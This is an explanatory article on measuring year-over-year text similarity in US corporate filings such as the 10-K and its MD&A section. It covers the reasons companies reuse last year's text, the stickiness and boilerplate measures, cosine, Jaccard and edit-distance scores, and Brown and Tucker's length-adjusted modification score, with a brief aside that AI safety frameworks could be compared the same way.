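# Year-over-year text similarity in corporate filings, and what it could show about AI safety frameworks

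## Annual reports and why their text repeats

Year-over-year text similarity measures how much of a document repeats the same author's previous version. Researchers in accounting and finance apply it mainly to the annual reports of US public companies, which reuse a lot of wording from one year to the next. They compare the words in two consecutive reports from one company and give the pair a score. How to interpret the score depends on the purpose of the reports and on why their writers start from last year's copy.

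### The 10-K and the 10-Q

Each year, companies file one annual report (Form 10-K) and three shorter quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. This requirement applies to companies subject to section 13(a) or 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). These are mainly companies with securities listed on an exchange and companies that have sold securities in a registered public offering. Anyone can read the filings on EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

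In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace the three 10-Qs in this schedule with a single half-yearly Form 10-S, which would leave fewer filings to compare. In *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, the lawyers Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026) say the plan, if adopted, would be the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, found that 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed it as of August 8, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

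A 10-K follows a fixed list of numbered items, so a researcher can compare each section with the same section from the year before. The Risk Factors section, Item 1A, lists what could harm the company, typically in order of importance. Legal Proceedings covers significant current and pending lawsuits. *How to read a 10-K*, a guide for business journalists, advises reporters to work out whether a listed risk is specific to the company or shared by its whole industry, a distinction that is also useful to researchers.

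The third section is Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain results and prospects in their own words. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that it made up about a quarter of the text of 10-Ks in 2013. In an interpretive release, the SEC (2003) described the section's purpose as letting investors see the company "through the eyes of management". Managers are supposed to put the financial statements in context and help investors judge whether past performance is a guide to the future. They must also disclose known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect, meaning one that would matter to an investor. The MD&A in a 10-Q is narrower. It supplements the last annual report, and managers are expected to report material changes to what that report covered in the quarter in which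 they happen.

### Why companies start from last year's text

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), a study of US filings from 1995 to 2014, treats repeating the most recent report as a company's default. The most obvious practical reason to do so is cost. Public companies spend $2.7 billion a year to file their annual reports, according to a figure from SEC Chair Paul Atkins in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). That figure covers annual reports as a whole, so it does not show how much writing new text each year would add. The main expense, though, is labor. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), Atkins complained that the rules on executive pay take up boards' and managers' time and require specialized lawyers, accountants and consultants. A team that updates the figures, dates and names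 in last year's file avoids much of that work.

It is also safer to reuse a sentence that passed last year's legal review and has drawn no complaint from the SEC or shareholders than to write a new one. After the SEC announced in December 2001 that it would look at the annual reports of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, its staff sent comment letters to more than 350 of them, many about MD&A. A drafter who has had to answer such a letter has good reason to keep wording that the staff did not question.

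The strongest pressure probably comes from the risk of lawsuits. Shareholders who lose money when bad news comes out can sue, claiming that the company should have warned them, and printed warnings are a defense. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a court can dismiss a claim about an optimistic forecast if the company included adequate warnings with it. A federal statute gives similar protection to forward-looking statements that come with "meaningful cautionary statements". Atkins raised the possibility that protection against lawsuits is now the main purpose of the Risk Factors section, which he called "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

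Deleting a warning can cost a company far more than repeating it. Suppose a bottler has warned of drought for six years and none has come. Repeating the warning in a seventh report costs almost nothing. If the bottler deletes it and a drought follows, plaintiffs' lawyers will compare the two reports to show that the company removed the warning.

The SEC's test for MD&A also favors including a warning when managers are in doubt. Managers who know of a trend or uncertainty may omit it if they conclude that it is not reasonably likely to occur. Otherwise, they must assume it will occur and disclose it, unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. The enforcement cases cited in the SEC's 2003 release include one against Caterpillar for failing to disclose how a subsidiary's foreign operations affected its results, and one against Sony for inadequately disclosing losses at Sony Pictures.

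In *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about their research, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence note that some people blame corporate attorneys for advising companies to disclose every related detail, material or not. They reply that unnecessary disclosure may raise the risk of litigation, because it adds to the information a company may later have to answer for. This is a fair argument against long reports but a weaker one against repetitive reports, since a new and specific statement gives a plaintiff more to use than a vague warning that has gone unchanged for ten years. A cautious lawyer could therefore accept the argument and still recommend reusing last year's text.

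### Stickiness, boilerplate and redundancy

Stickiness is how much a company repeats its own previous report. If the bottler writes "We buy most of our glass from one supplier in Ohio" in 2024 and again in 2025, the sentence is sticky.

Boilerplate is standard wording that many companies share. A warning that some event "could have a material adverse effect on our business" would fit a bottler, a bank or a drug maker equally well.

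Redundancy is repetition inside a single document. The bottler's 2025 report is redundant if the Ohio sentence appears under Risk Factors and again in MD&A.

Dyer and colleagues turned these ideas into word counts for 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies, filed between 1996 and 2013. They looked for phrases or sentences that recur, and then counted all the words in the sentences where they found them:

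| Property | What makes a sentence count |
|---|---|
| Stickiness | It contains at least one eight-word phrase from the same company's previous 10-K |
| Boilerplate | It contains a four-word phrase that is extremely common across all companies that year |
| Redundancy | It appears word for word elsewhere in the same 10-K |

About two thirds of the words in the median report counted as sticky, but the rule can also count new text as sticky. Suppose the bottler's 2025 sentence reads "We buy most of our glass from one supplier in Ohio, which has told us it will close." The first eleven words are last year's, so the entire sentence counts as sticky, including the supplier's planned closure, which an investor would most want to know about. The redundancy count requires an exact match, and Dyer and colleagues think it almost certainly understates the true level.

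A sentence can belong to all these categories at once, but an edit can also make a report fit one category more and another less. Suppose the bottler replaces the Ohio sentence with one saying that it depends on third-party suppliers. Its report becomes less sticky, because the text changed, and more boilerplate, because any manufacturer could have written the new sentence. A reader who looked only at the year-over-year comparison would see that the company updated its disclosure, but not that it now tells investors less than before.

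### Two ways to read an unchanged page

Suppose the bottler's 2025 report matches its 2024 report almost word for word. Either managers know something new that they have withheld or not bothered to add, or nothing worth reporting has happened. In the second case, the old text is still accurate and repeating it is honest.

A researcher can't tell from the text alone, or from the stock market's reaction, whether managers had no news or were holding it back. Dyer and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the accounting researchers Brown and Tucker, who found that share prices respond less to MD&As that companies update less. One would expect that weaker response in either case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs facts from outside the document, such as a lost customer or the next year's earnings.

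When a company normally repeats its text, a change is easier to interpret because somebody decided to make it, usually for a reason. Cohen and colleagues concluded that changes in wording carried important new information for investors, according to *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work. Most of the changes were negative in tone. The summary tentatively links this to successful class-action suits over bad news that companies had underreported, which fits the lopsided costs described above.

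Unchanged text is also more suspicious in some sections than in others. A company can depend on one supplier for decades, and the sentence describing that dependence can stay the same throughout. There is less reason for a discussion of this year's results to repeat last year's text. Dyer and colleagues note that some topics may lend themselves to repetitive language, and they take no position on whether stickiness is bad.

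### The SEC's complaints

The SEC has repeatedly tried to improve MD&A. In 1980 it gave the section its present form, replacing fairly rigid rules with general requirements, partly to avoid boilerplate. Its staff issued guidance the next year. In 1987 the agency asked the public whether MD&A was adequate, and in 1989 it published a longer interpretation of the rules. In a 2003 release, it still complained that too many companies presented MD&A in a way that was unnecessarily long, difficult to understand and confusing.

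In its 2003 release, the SEC objected to every kind of repetition defined above. On redundancy, it warned that duplicative disclosure can overwhelm readers and hide what is material, and it cited the discussion of line items in the accounts as a frequent example. On boilerplate, it wrote that generic language and stock disclaimers are generally unhelpful. On stickiness, it told companies to review the issues they had raised in earlier periods and to cut or revise whatever was out of date. It also expected the introduction to MD&A to change over time, because the matters in it "do not generally remain static from period to period". For this part of the report, at least, the SEC presumes that unchanged text has been neglected.

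Law firms passed the SEC's message on to companies. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Issues MD&A Interpretive Guidance* (2004), for example, advised them to draft the section afresh instead of repeating the format of prior years with updated numbers. But the SEC's release created no new legal requirements and did not change the economics of drafting. Stickiness kept rising until at least 2013, the last year in Dyer and colleagues' data.

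The Risk Factors section followed a similar path. Atkins was an SEC commissioner in 2005, when the agency extended the section from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports, and he recalls that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried managers most. It is now on average one of the longest sections of the 10-K. SEC rules already discouraged generic risks, and in 2020 the agency began requiring a summary from any company whose section exceeds fifteen pages. Some companies may have cut their text to avoid writing one. Many more, by Atkins's account, kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew. Atkins is arguing for reform, and a long section isn't necessarily a reused one, but the episode suggests that companies would rather add a summary than shorten their list of warnings.

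In February 2026 Atkins suggested two remedies. The SEC or the company could publish a standing list of risks common to most businesses outside the annual report, and companies could refer to it instead of writing their own. Or the SEC could protect companies from certain fraud claims when they leave out the effects of widely publicized events that are likely to affect most businesses. Both ideas are aimed at boilerplate and would do little about stickiness, since the bottler with one glass supplier would still have the same specific risk to describe every year.

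AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which they revise over time. In a safety framework, a developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Readers can compare each new version with the previous one, much as investors can compare two 10-Ks.

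## Four ways to score the similarity of two versions

The average 10-K in the sample that Cohen and colleagues studied has about 44,500 words, so comparing one report with the previous year's by hand means reading nearly 90,000. Researchers instead use a program that cleans both files, counts the words and returns a similarity score, which is higher when the two versions are more alike. The researcher's choices at each step can produce very different scores for the same pair of reports.

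### From a filing to a list of words

The program starts by downloading the filings from EDGAR, which identifies each company by a number called the Central Index Key. *How Much of a 10-K Matters* (2026), a study of companies in the Nasdaq-100 stock index, used these numbers to collect 1,383 10-Ks while keeping to EDGAR's limit of ten requests a second. Downloads can have gaps. McDonald, a finance researcher at the University of Notre Dame, recalls in *Stage One 10-X Parse Data* that one of the SEC's index files was once corrupted and that 110 filings from the last quarter of 2015 later went missing. Each missing report prevents two year-over-year comparisons, one with the year before and one with the year after.

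Prose is the smaller part of a downloaded file. The rest includes formatting code, images converted into strings of characters, and XBRL, a system of tags that lets computers read the figures in the accounts. In McDonald's example, a 10-K from February 2015 shrinks from 22 million characters to about 284,000 after his program removes this material and the tables. If the code stayed in, a company that switched to new filing software would appear to have rewritten its report.

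Tables are hard to remove because some companies wrap ordinary paragraphs in table code. Potomac Electric Power did this with all the text in a 2004 filing, according to Loughran and McDonald's survey of research methods, *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance* (2016). A program that deleted every table would have deleted the whole report. McDonald's program therefore deletes a table only if digits make up more than 10 percent of its letters and digits. Cohen and colleagues set the limit at 15 percent.

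To score the Risk Factors section or the MD&A separately, the program has to find where each section begins and ends. It searches for headings that fit a pattern, such as a line with the word "Item", a number and a title. Cohen and colleagues started with that pattern and added exceptions over many passes through the filings. Loughran and McDonald note that "Item 7" also appears in the table of contents and in cross-references, that some companies misspell the title of the MD&A or label it Item 6, and that others put the whole section in an exhibit. If the program makes a mistake in one year and not the next, it will compare a full section with a fragment and report a large change.

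The length of the extracted text is a rough check on whether a program captured the whole section. Zhao (2021), in the S&P Global research paper *U.S. Filings*, reports that the MD&A in a 10-K averages about 10,300 words among companies in the Russell 3000 stock index. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026), which starts each MD&A at the first "Item 7" in the file, reports an average of about 6,800 characters, or little more than 1,000 words. The samples contain different companies, but the gap is so large that the 2026 paper's program probably missed much of the text. Researchers have begun to use language models to find the sections, as in *Utilizing Pre-trained and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation* (2025).

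Next, the program pairs each report with the one for the same period a year earlier. A 10-K goes with the previous 10-K, and the 10-Q for the first quarter of 2005 goes with the 10-Q for the first quarter of 2004. Cohen and colleagues do this because sales, and how companies discuss them, are often seasonal. A bottler will write more about hot weather in its summer report than in its spring report, even if the business hasn't changed.

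The program then splits the text at spaces and punctuation and decides which pieces are words. If it accepts "2024" as a word, the dates alone will make every report differ from the last one. Loughran and McDonald keep only the pieces that appear in a dictionary of more than 80,000 words. They leave out "I" and "a" because companies often use single letters to label list items.

Cleaning leaves a list of words and the number of times each one occurs. Researchers call this a "bag of words" because it does not record their order. It may also give some sections more influence than a reader would expect. In the Nasdaq-100 study, the Risk Factors section took up only 10 to 15 percent of a filing's length but supplied about 57 percent of the words left after cleaning. A similarity score for those "full" filings would therefore mostly measure the similarity of their Risk Factors sections.

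Researchers can skip the cleaning by downloading the University of Notre Dame's *Cleaned and Raw 10-X Files*, which cover 1993 to 2021. The cleaned set is 44 gigabytes compressed, compared with 367 for the originals. Starting from the same text also makes it easier to repeat someone else's study.

### The four measures

Cohen and colleagues use four measures and illustrate them with three short sentences:

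- A: We expect demand to increase.
- B: We expect worldwide demand to increase.
- C: We expect weakness in sales.

B adds one word to A, while C gives investors much worse news. Counting the words in each sentence gives this table:

| | we | expect | worldwide | demand | to | increase | weakness | in | sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
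| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Cosine similarity** compares two rows of this table. For each word, the program multiplies the count in one document by the count in the other, and then adds up the results. It divides the total by the "length" of each row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts:

cosine similarity = Σ(x × y) ÷ (√Σx² × √Σy²)

Here x and y are the counts of a word in the first and second documents, and Σ means "add up over all words". A and B share five words, each occurring once, so the top of the fraction is 5. The lengths of A and B are √5 and √6, so the score is 5 ÷ (√5 × √6), or 0.91. A and C share only "we" and "expect", so their score is 2 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.40. Identical documents score 1, and documents with no words in common score 0.

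The score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one for each document. Only the arrows' directions matter, so the score depends on the proportions of the words and not on their total number. If the bottler's 2025 filing were just its 2024 report pasted in twice, every word count would double and the cosine similarity would still be 1.

**Jaccard similarity** ignores how often a word occurs:

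Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both documents ÷ distinct words in either document

A and B share five of their six distinct words, so their Jaccard score is 0.83. A and C share two of eight, so theirs is 0.25. Suppose the bottler mentions drought once in its 2024 report and forty times in its 2025 report. Because "drought" appears in both reports, the added mentions don't change the Jaccard score, but they will usually lower the cosine score a little.

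**Minimum edit distance** is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one document into the other. Turning A into B takes one edit, adding "worldwide". Turning A into C takes six, deleting "demand", "to" and "increase" and adding "weakness", "in" and "sales". Some programs count replacing one word with another as a single edit, which makes the distance between A and C three.

A distance is higher when documents are less alike, so Cohen and colleagues convert it into a score between 0 and 1. They don't give the formula for this. One simple method would be:

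edit similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ total words in both documents)

With additions and deletions counted separately, this gives 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, for A and B, and 1 − 6/10, or 0.40, for A and C. These figures happen to match the cosine scores, but the two measures can differ widely. If the bottler moves a page from the front of its report to the back, the word counts stay the same and the cosine similarity is 1. The edit distance goes up because the program has to delete the page in one place and add it in another.

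The fourth measure, which Cohen and colleagues call **simple similarity**, uses the "Track Changes" function in Microsoft Word or the Unix program "diff". Both tools line up two documents and mark what is different. The researchers count the words in all the marked additions, deletions and changes, and divide by the average length of the two documents to get a change ratio, c. They then turn it into a similarity score:

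simple similarity = (largest c in the sample − c) ÷ largest c in the sample

The largest c comes from the pair of documents that changed most, so a pair's score depends partly on the other documents in the sample. For A and B, c is 1 ÷ 5.5, or 0.18. For A and C, it is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. If these are the only pairs in the sample, the largest c is 1.2, so A and B score 0.85 and A and C score 0.

If we add a pair of five-word sentences with no words in common, all ten words count as changed and the average length is five, so c is 2 for that pair. This new maximum raises the score for A and B to 0.91 and the score for A and C from 0 to 0.40, although A, B and C haven't changed. A simple similarity of 0.40 in one study therefore can't be compared with 0.40 in another.

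### Stop words, weights and word sequences

A few common words account for a large share of any English text. The top five in 10-Ks and 10-Qs are "the", "of", "and", "to" and "in", according to Loughran and McDonald. These words have a big effect on cosine similarity because it multiplies word counts. Suppose one text consists of "the" 100 times and "drought" five times, and another consists of "the" 100 times and "recall" five times. Their cosine similarity is 10,000 ÷ 10,025, or 0.998, even though the texts are about different problems. Their Jaccard similarity is only 0.33, because they share one of three distinct words.

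The simplest remedy is to delete common words, called stop words, before counting. In the example of drought and recall, this reduces the cosine similarity to 0. In the three sentences, it removes "we", "to" and "in". A and B then share three words and score 0.87 instead of 0.91, while A and C share only "expect" and score 0.33 instead of 0.40.

Cohen and colleagues left stop words in the text for their main results. When they removed them in a separate test, the link between changes in text and later share returns became stronger. But they also switched to the cleaned files from Notre Dame for that test, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from removing stop words.

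A gentler method is to keep every word but give common ones less weight. The best-known version is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The weight of a word depends on how many documents in a collection contain it:

inverse document frequency = log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

A word that appears in every document has a weight of log 1, which is 0. The program multiplies this weight by a measure of how often the word occurs in the document. Loughran and McDonald use 1 + log(count) instead of the plain count, so the fortieth mention of "drought" adds much less than the second. They also divide by 1 + log(average count per word in the document) to adjust for differences between documents, but this doesn't change a cosine score.

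If A, B and C are the whole collection, "we" and "expect" appear in all three sentences and get a weight of 0. "Demand", "to" and "increase" appear in two, so each gets a weight of log(3/2), or 0.41. "Worldwide" appears in one, so its weight is log 3, or 1.10. "Worldwide" now counts for nearly three times as much as "demand", "to" or "increase", and the cosine similarity of A and B drops from 0.91 to 0.54. The score for A and C drops to 0 because the only words they share have no weight.

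The results depend heavily on the choice of collection. If it contains the filings of every company, tf-idf reduces the influence of wording that all companies use. Zhao instead uses a collection of just two documents, the same section in a company's current and previous filings. The formula above would fail here, since every word found in both years would get a weight of log(2/2), or 0, and every pair would score 0. Zhao's version avoids this:

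adjusted weight = log((number of documents + 1) ÷ (number of documents containing the word + 1)) + 1

With two documents, a word found in both years has a weight of 1 and a word found in only one year has a weight of 1.41. With stop words removed, A and B would score 0.78, and A and C 0.20. This version gives new and deleted words more weight, but it doesn't distinguish common words from rare ones, so "business" and "drought" get the same weight if both appear in both years.

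In earlier work on the tone of filings, Loughran and McDonald found that tf-idf fitted the data better than simple proportions. They still warn that having so many weighting schemes gives researchers too much freedom in choosing one. Someone who tried ten schemes and published only the most successful would probably overstate the result.

Counts of single words ignore word order, even when stop words are removed or the words are weighted. "The supplier sued the company" and "The company sued the supplier" contain the same words, so their cosine similarity is 1 with any of these methods. A program can tell them apart by counting sequences of words, called n-grams, instead of single words. The two sentences share three of their four two-word sequences, for a cosine similarity of 0.75, and none of their three-word sequences, for a similarity of 0. Dyer and colleagues also use sequences, of eight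 words each, to count sticky words.

In the example from Cohen and colleagues, A contains four word pairs: "we expect", "expect demand", "demand to" and "to increase". B adds "worldwide", which breaks up the second pair and creates two new ones. A and B therefore share three pairs and score 0.67, while A and C share only "we expect" and score 0.25. Longer sequences detect exact copying better but make the score more sensitive to trivial edits.

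The cosine similarity of the same sentences thus varies a good deal with the method of counting:

| Method | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word counts | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Stop words removed | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Stop words removed, Zhao's weights | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Word pairs | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| tf-idf with all three sentences as the collection | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Every method gives A and B the higher score, but with real filings, changing the method can change which of two companies appears to have revised its report more. All of these methods also miss synonyms. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets* (2026) notes that a word count treats "oncology" and "cancer treatment" as unrelated. Newer measures try to fix this with language models.

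### Scores for real filings

Cohen and colleagues calculated scores for 327,130 filings. About three quarters of the reports in their sample are 10-Qs, so the figures mainly describe quarterly reports:

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest 1% at or below | Median | Highest 1% at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
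| Minimum edit distance | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Simple similarity | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The median filing has a cosine similarity of 0.95, which sounds like almost no change, but a Jaccard similarity of 0.41, which sounds like a thorough rewrite. Much of the gap comes from common words, which raise the cosine score because they occur so often in both years. The Jaccard score counts each distinct word only once, so "the" matters no more than a word that appears a single time in one of the two reports. A long report contains many such rare words, and they lower the score.

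The low scores for simple similarity are more puzzling. A mean of 0.15 implies that the average pair's change ratio was 85 percent as large as that of the most heavily changed pair in the sample. Part of the reason may be that "diff" normally compares text line by line. If a company adds a few words near the start of a paragraph and this shifts the rest of the text, the program can mark every line in the paragraph as changed.

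One percent of the filings have cosine scores of 0.14 or less, and many of these are probably processing errors, such as a file that lost most of its text in cleaning. Even two long English documents on unrelated subjects would normally score far higher, because both are full of words like "the" and "of".

The measures often disagree about which filings changed most. The table below shows the correlations between them, where 1 would mean that two measures move in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relationship:

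| | Cosine | Jaccard | Minimum edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.60 | | |
| Minimum edit distance | 0.50 | 0.79 | |
| Simple similarity | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Jaccard and minimum edit distance agree fairly well. Cosine and simple similarity barely agree, so a company could easily rank among the biggest changers on one and look ordinary on the other. A finding that holds for all four measures is therefore stronger evidence than one that holds only for the measure a researcher chose.

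A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same measure and the same sample. A score of 0.75 is well below average for cosine similarity but close to the top 1 percent for Jaccard. Averages for the same measure also differ between studies. Zhao found an average cosine similarity of 0.93 for the MD&A, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A score of 0.90 is below average there but above average in Cohen and colleagues' sample of whole filings.

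Cohen and colleagues found that the MD&A had the lowest average similarity from one year to the next of any section of the 10-K. The higher average in Zhao's data therefore more likely comes from the choice of companies, the later period or cleaner extraction of the text than from the MD&A changing less than other sections. Document length can also affect scores, so Brown and Tucker adjust for it in their measure.

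For their main test, Cohen and colleagues rank companies by score, separately for each measure. They then compare the fifth whose filings changed most, the changers, with the fifth whose filings changed least, the non-changers. Because each company is ranked against others in the sample on the same measure, it doesn't matter that a typical cosine score is 0.95 and a typical Jaccard score is 0.41.

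Ranking works less well for short sections. The part of the 10-K on internal controls averages about 500 words in Zhao's data, and many companies repeat it exactly, so they all score 1 and can't be ranked against each other.

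## The modification score for management's discussion

A company that repeats last year's MD&A may have had little new to report. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, tested whether companies revise the section when they do have something to report. Using data from 1997 to 2006, they scored how much each MD&A had changed since the year before and compared the score with how much the company's business had changed. Their paper introduced cosine similarity to accounting research.

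### Comparing the text with the business

The SEC had already expressed concern that MD&As gave investors too little information. Brown and Tucker made this concern measurable by treating an MD&A as potentially uninformative if it does not change appreciably after significant economic changes at the company.

SEC rules support this test. According to FindLaw's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the discussion of results must cover unusual events and any major economic change that had a material effect on income. The bottler from the earlier examples would have to add new text if it lost its biggest customer or doubled its debt, but it might not have to in an ordinary year.

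This gives four possible cases:

| | MD&A mostly unchanged | MD&A heavily revised |
|---|---|---|
| **Business steady** | Reasonable: there is little to add | Puzzling: perhaps a new writer, or a new format |
| **Business changed a lot** | Suspect: managers may have left something out | Reasonable: the text reflects the change |

A similarity score shows only which column a company belongs in. To find the row, a researcher needs a measure of economic change from outside the MD&A, such as the change in profit or debt in the company's accounts. The size of the change matters more than its direction, because a jump in profit from $2 million to $9 million needs as much explaining as a drop from $9 million to $2 million.

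With thousands of companies, a researcher can then test for a link between the two measures with a regression. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in text = a + b × size of economic change + everything else

A positive b means that companies whose businesses changed more also tend to revise their MD&As more. If b is zero, the amount of revision is unrelated to how much the business changed, and the SEC would have good reason to worry.

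### How the score works

The score starts with the word counts and cosine similarity described in the previous section. The program weights the words and calculates the cosine similarity of this year's MD&A and last year's. It then subtracts the result from 1:

raw score = 1 − cosine similarity

This turns a measure of likeness into a measure of change, running from 0 (no change) to 1.

Amel-Zadeh and Faasse (2016), in *The Information Content of 10-K Narratives*, calculated a score of this kind for 28,712 annual reports filed between 1993 and 2014. They also tried a character-level edit distance, but it was too sensitive to companies moving paragraphs around. Using one minus cosine, they found an average MD&A change score of 0.084 and a median of 0.063. Most companies therefore score near the bottom of the scale, and companies can count as heavy revisers because of fairly small differences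 in the score.

Those differences are hard to interpret because long documents tend to look more alike than short ones. The longer a text is, the more reliably it shows how often its author uses each word. Similarly, two people who each toss a coin ten times may easily get three heads and seven heads, but if they each toss it ten thousand times, both will get close to half heads.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a writer produces two documents of n words each by drawing every word independently at random from the same vocabulary. Let S be the chance that two words drawn this way are the same.

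The top of the cosine formula counts the matches between a word in one document and a word in the other. There are n × n such pairs, so we expect n²S matches. The bottom of the formula compares each document with itself. Here n of the pairs match a word with itself, which always succeeds, and the other n(n − 1) pairs match with chance S. Dividing one by the other gives:

expected cosine similarity ≈ n²S ÷ (n + n(n − 1)S) = nS ÷ (1 + (n − 1)S)

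If S is 0.01, a plausible figure for English text with its common words left in, the results are:

| Length of each document | Expected cosine similarity | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 words | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 words | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The writer behaves the same way in each row, but the raw score falls from 0.50 to 0.01. Removing common words reduces S, which weakens the effect of chance matches but doesn't solve the problem. If S drops to 0.002, it takes 5,000 words instead of 1,000 to reach a similarity of 0.91.

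Real MD&As differ from this model because companies copy sentences instead of drawing words at random. But MD&As still vary a lot in length (the average in Amel-Zadeh and Faasse's sample was 7,470 words), so a ranking by raw score, without an adjustment for length, would tend to class companies with short MD&As as heavy revisers and those with long ones as light revisers.

Brown and Tucker therefore remove the part of the raw score that document length predicts. The way to do this is to fit a curve through the raw scores of all the MD&As, with length on the horizontal axis. The height of the curve at a given length is the expected score for an MD&A of that length. Then:

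modification score = raw score − expected score

Suppose the curve gives an expected score of 0.14 for an MD&A of 3,000 words and 0.06 for one of 12,000 words. The bottler's MD&A has 3,000 words and a raw score of 0.12, while a brewer's has 12,000 words and a raw score of 0.10. Subtracting the expected scores gives the bottler −0.02 and the brewer +0.04, so the brewer now ranks higher, although the bottler had the higher raw score. The bottler's negative score means only that its text changed less than is usual for an MD&A of that length.

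Long MD&As may also look similar from year to year because companies have filled them with text they keep copying. The curve can't separate this habit from the arithmetic effect of length, so the adjustment removes both. A company that pads its MD&A with old material is then compared with others that do the same, and its score looks more normal than it should.

Amel-Zadeh and Faasse did not adjust the change score for length, but instead included disclosure length as a separate variable in their regressions. This has a similar effect, since the regression then compares companies whose disclosures are about equally long. It doesn't help with ranking companies or following the average score over time, because those uses rely on the score alone.

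### Companies revise more when their business changes more

Brown and Tucker found that companies with larger recent economic changes modified their MD&As more than companies with smaller ones. On average, then, MD&As reflect changes in the business, as the SEC intends.

This is reassuring, but it is a fairly easy test to pass. If the bottler's sales rose last year and fell this year, it has to replace "increased" with "decreased" and "strong demand" with "weak demand". Those edits raise its score even if it never explains in the MD&A why people are buying fewer bottles.

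The opposite problem arises with figures. Amel-Zadeh and Faasse removed numbers before comparing the texts, and they point out that a disclosure in which only the numbers change will show no change. If the bottler wrote last year that sales fell 4 percent and writes this year that they fell 40 percent, the difference will not affect a score of this kind.

Among thousands of companies, a few hundred could also say nothing about a collapse in their business, and b would still be positive if most of the others revised their text properly. To find those few hundred, a researcher could look for modification scores far below what the regression predicts from the companies' economic changes. Those companies' MD&As would be worth reading, though the low scores wouldn't prove that anyone had hidden anything.

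### Share prices move more, but analysts' forecasts do not

If investors learn something from a revised MD&A, the share price should move when the company files it. But the price may not move, because companies usually announce their earnings before they file the 10-K, so investors already know the main figures. According to Amel-Zadeh and Faasse, an early study by Easton and Zmijewski (1993) found no significant market reaction to 10-K filings.

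Brown and Tucker found that share prices responded more strongly to a 10-K when the MD&A's modification score was higher. They measured the size of the response and ignored its direction, so a 5 percent rise counted the same as a 5 percent fall. This suits the score, which measures how much the wording changed, not whether the news was good or bad.

Amel-Zadeh and Faasse measured each company's return relative to the market from the day before the filing to two days after it. The average movement, up or down, was 5.63 percent. An MD&A change score one standard deviation higher was associated with a movement 37 basis points larger, which would bring the average to 6.00 percent. This modest effect would be hard to notice in a single company but is easy to detect in a sample of this size.

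A company in upheaval may revise its whole 10-K, so the market could be reacting to a section other than the MD&A. Amel-Zadeh and Faasse also scored the footnotes to the accounts and found that an equally unusual change there went with a movement only 7 basis points larger, a weak association, so the MD&A seems to matter more. They did not score the Risk Factors section, which could account for part of the effect.

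They also found that companies that changed their MD&As more tended to have lower returns around the filing date, which suggests that the new text was bad news on average.

Brown and Tucker also tested whether financial analysts revised their earnings forecasts more after a heavily modified MD&A. They found no association between the modification score and forecast revisions, and suggest that investors use the information in the MD&A but analysts do not.

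That result is odd, because reading company reports is part of an analyst's job. One possible explanation is that even analysts have limited attention, and Driskill, Kirk and Tucker (2020) found evidence of this in *Concurrent earnings announcements and analysts' information production*. An analyst who covers many companies may have little time for a long document that arrives after the earnings announcement.

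But the result doesn't show that analysts ignored the MD&A, because an earnings forecast covers only part of what investors care about. Suppose the bottler's new text reveals that a large loan comes due in three years and the bank may not renew it. The share price could fall at once, but a careful analyst would have no reason to change a forecast of next year's earnings. Analysts may also have learned the same facts earlier by questioning managers.

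### Scores and price responses both fell

Brown and Tucker found that modification scores fell over their sample period even as MD&As became longer, and that share prices responded less to a given score over time. They took the two declines together as a sign that the MD&A had become less useful to investors.

Longer documents look more alike, so raw scores would have drifted down as MD&As grew, even if companies had revised their text as diligently as before. Adjusting the scores for length should remove that drift, but only to the extent that the fitted curve accurately describes the effect of length.

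The decline is also surprising because adding text should raise a company's score that year. If the bottler adds a page on water rights, its score goes up unless the new page uses the same words in the same proportions as the old pages. Companies were adding text, yet their scores fell. A likely reason is that they kept nearly everything they had already written, so each year's additions were small compared with the growing amount of old text.

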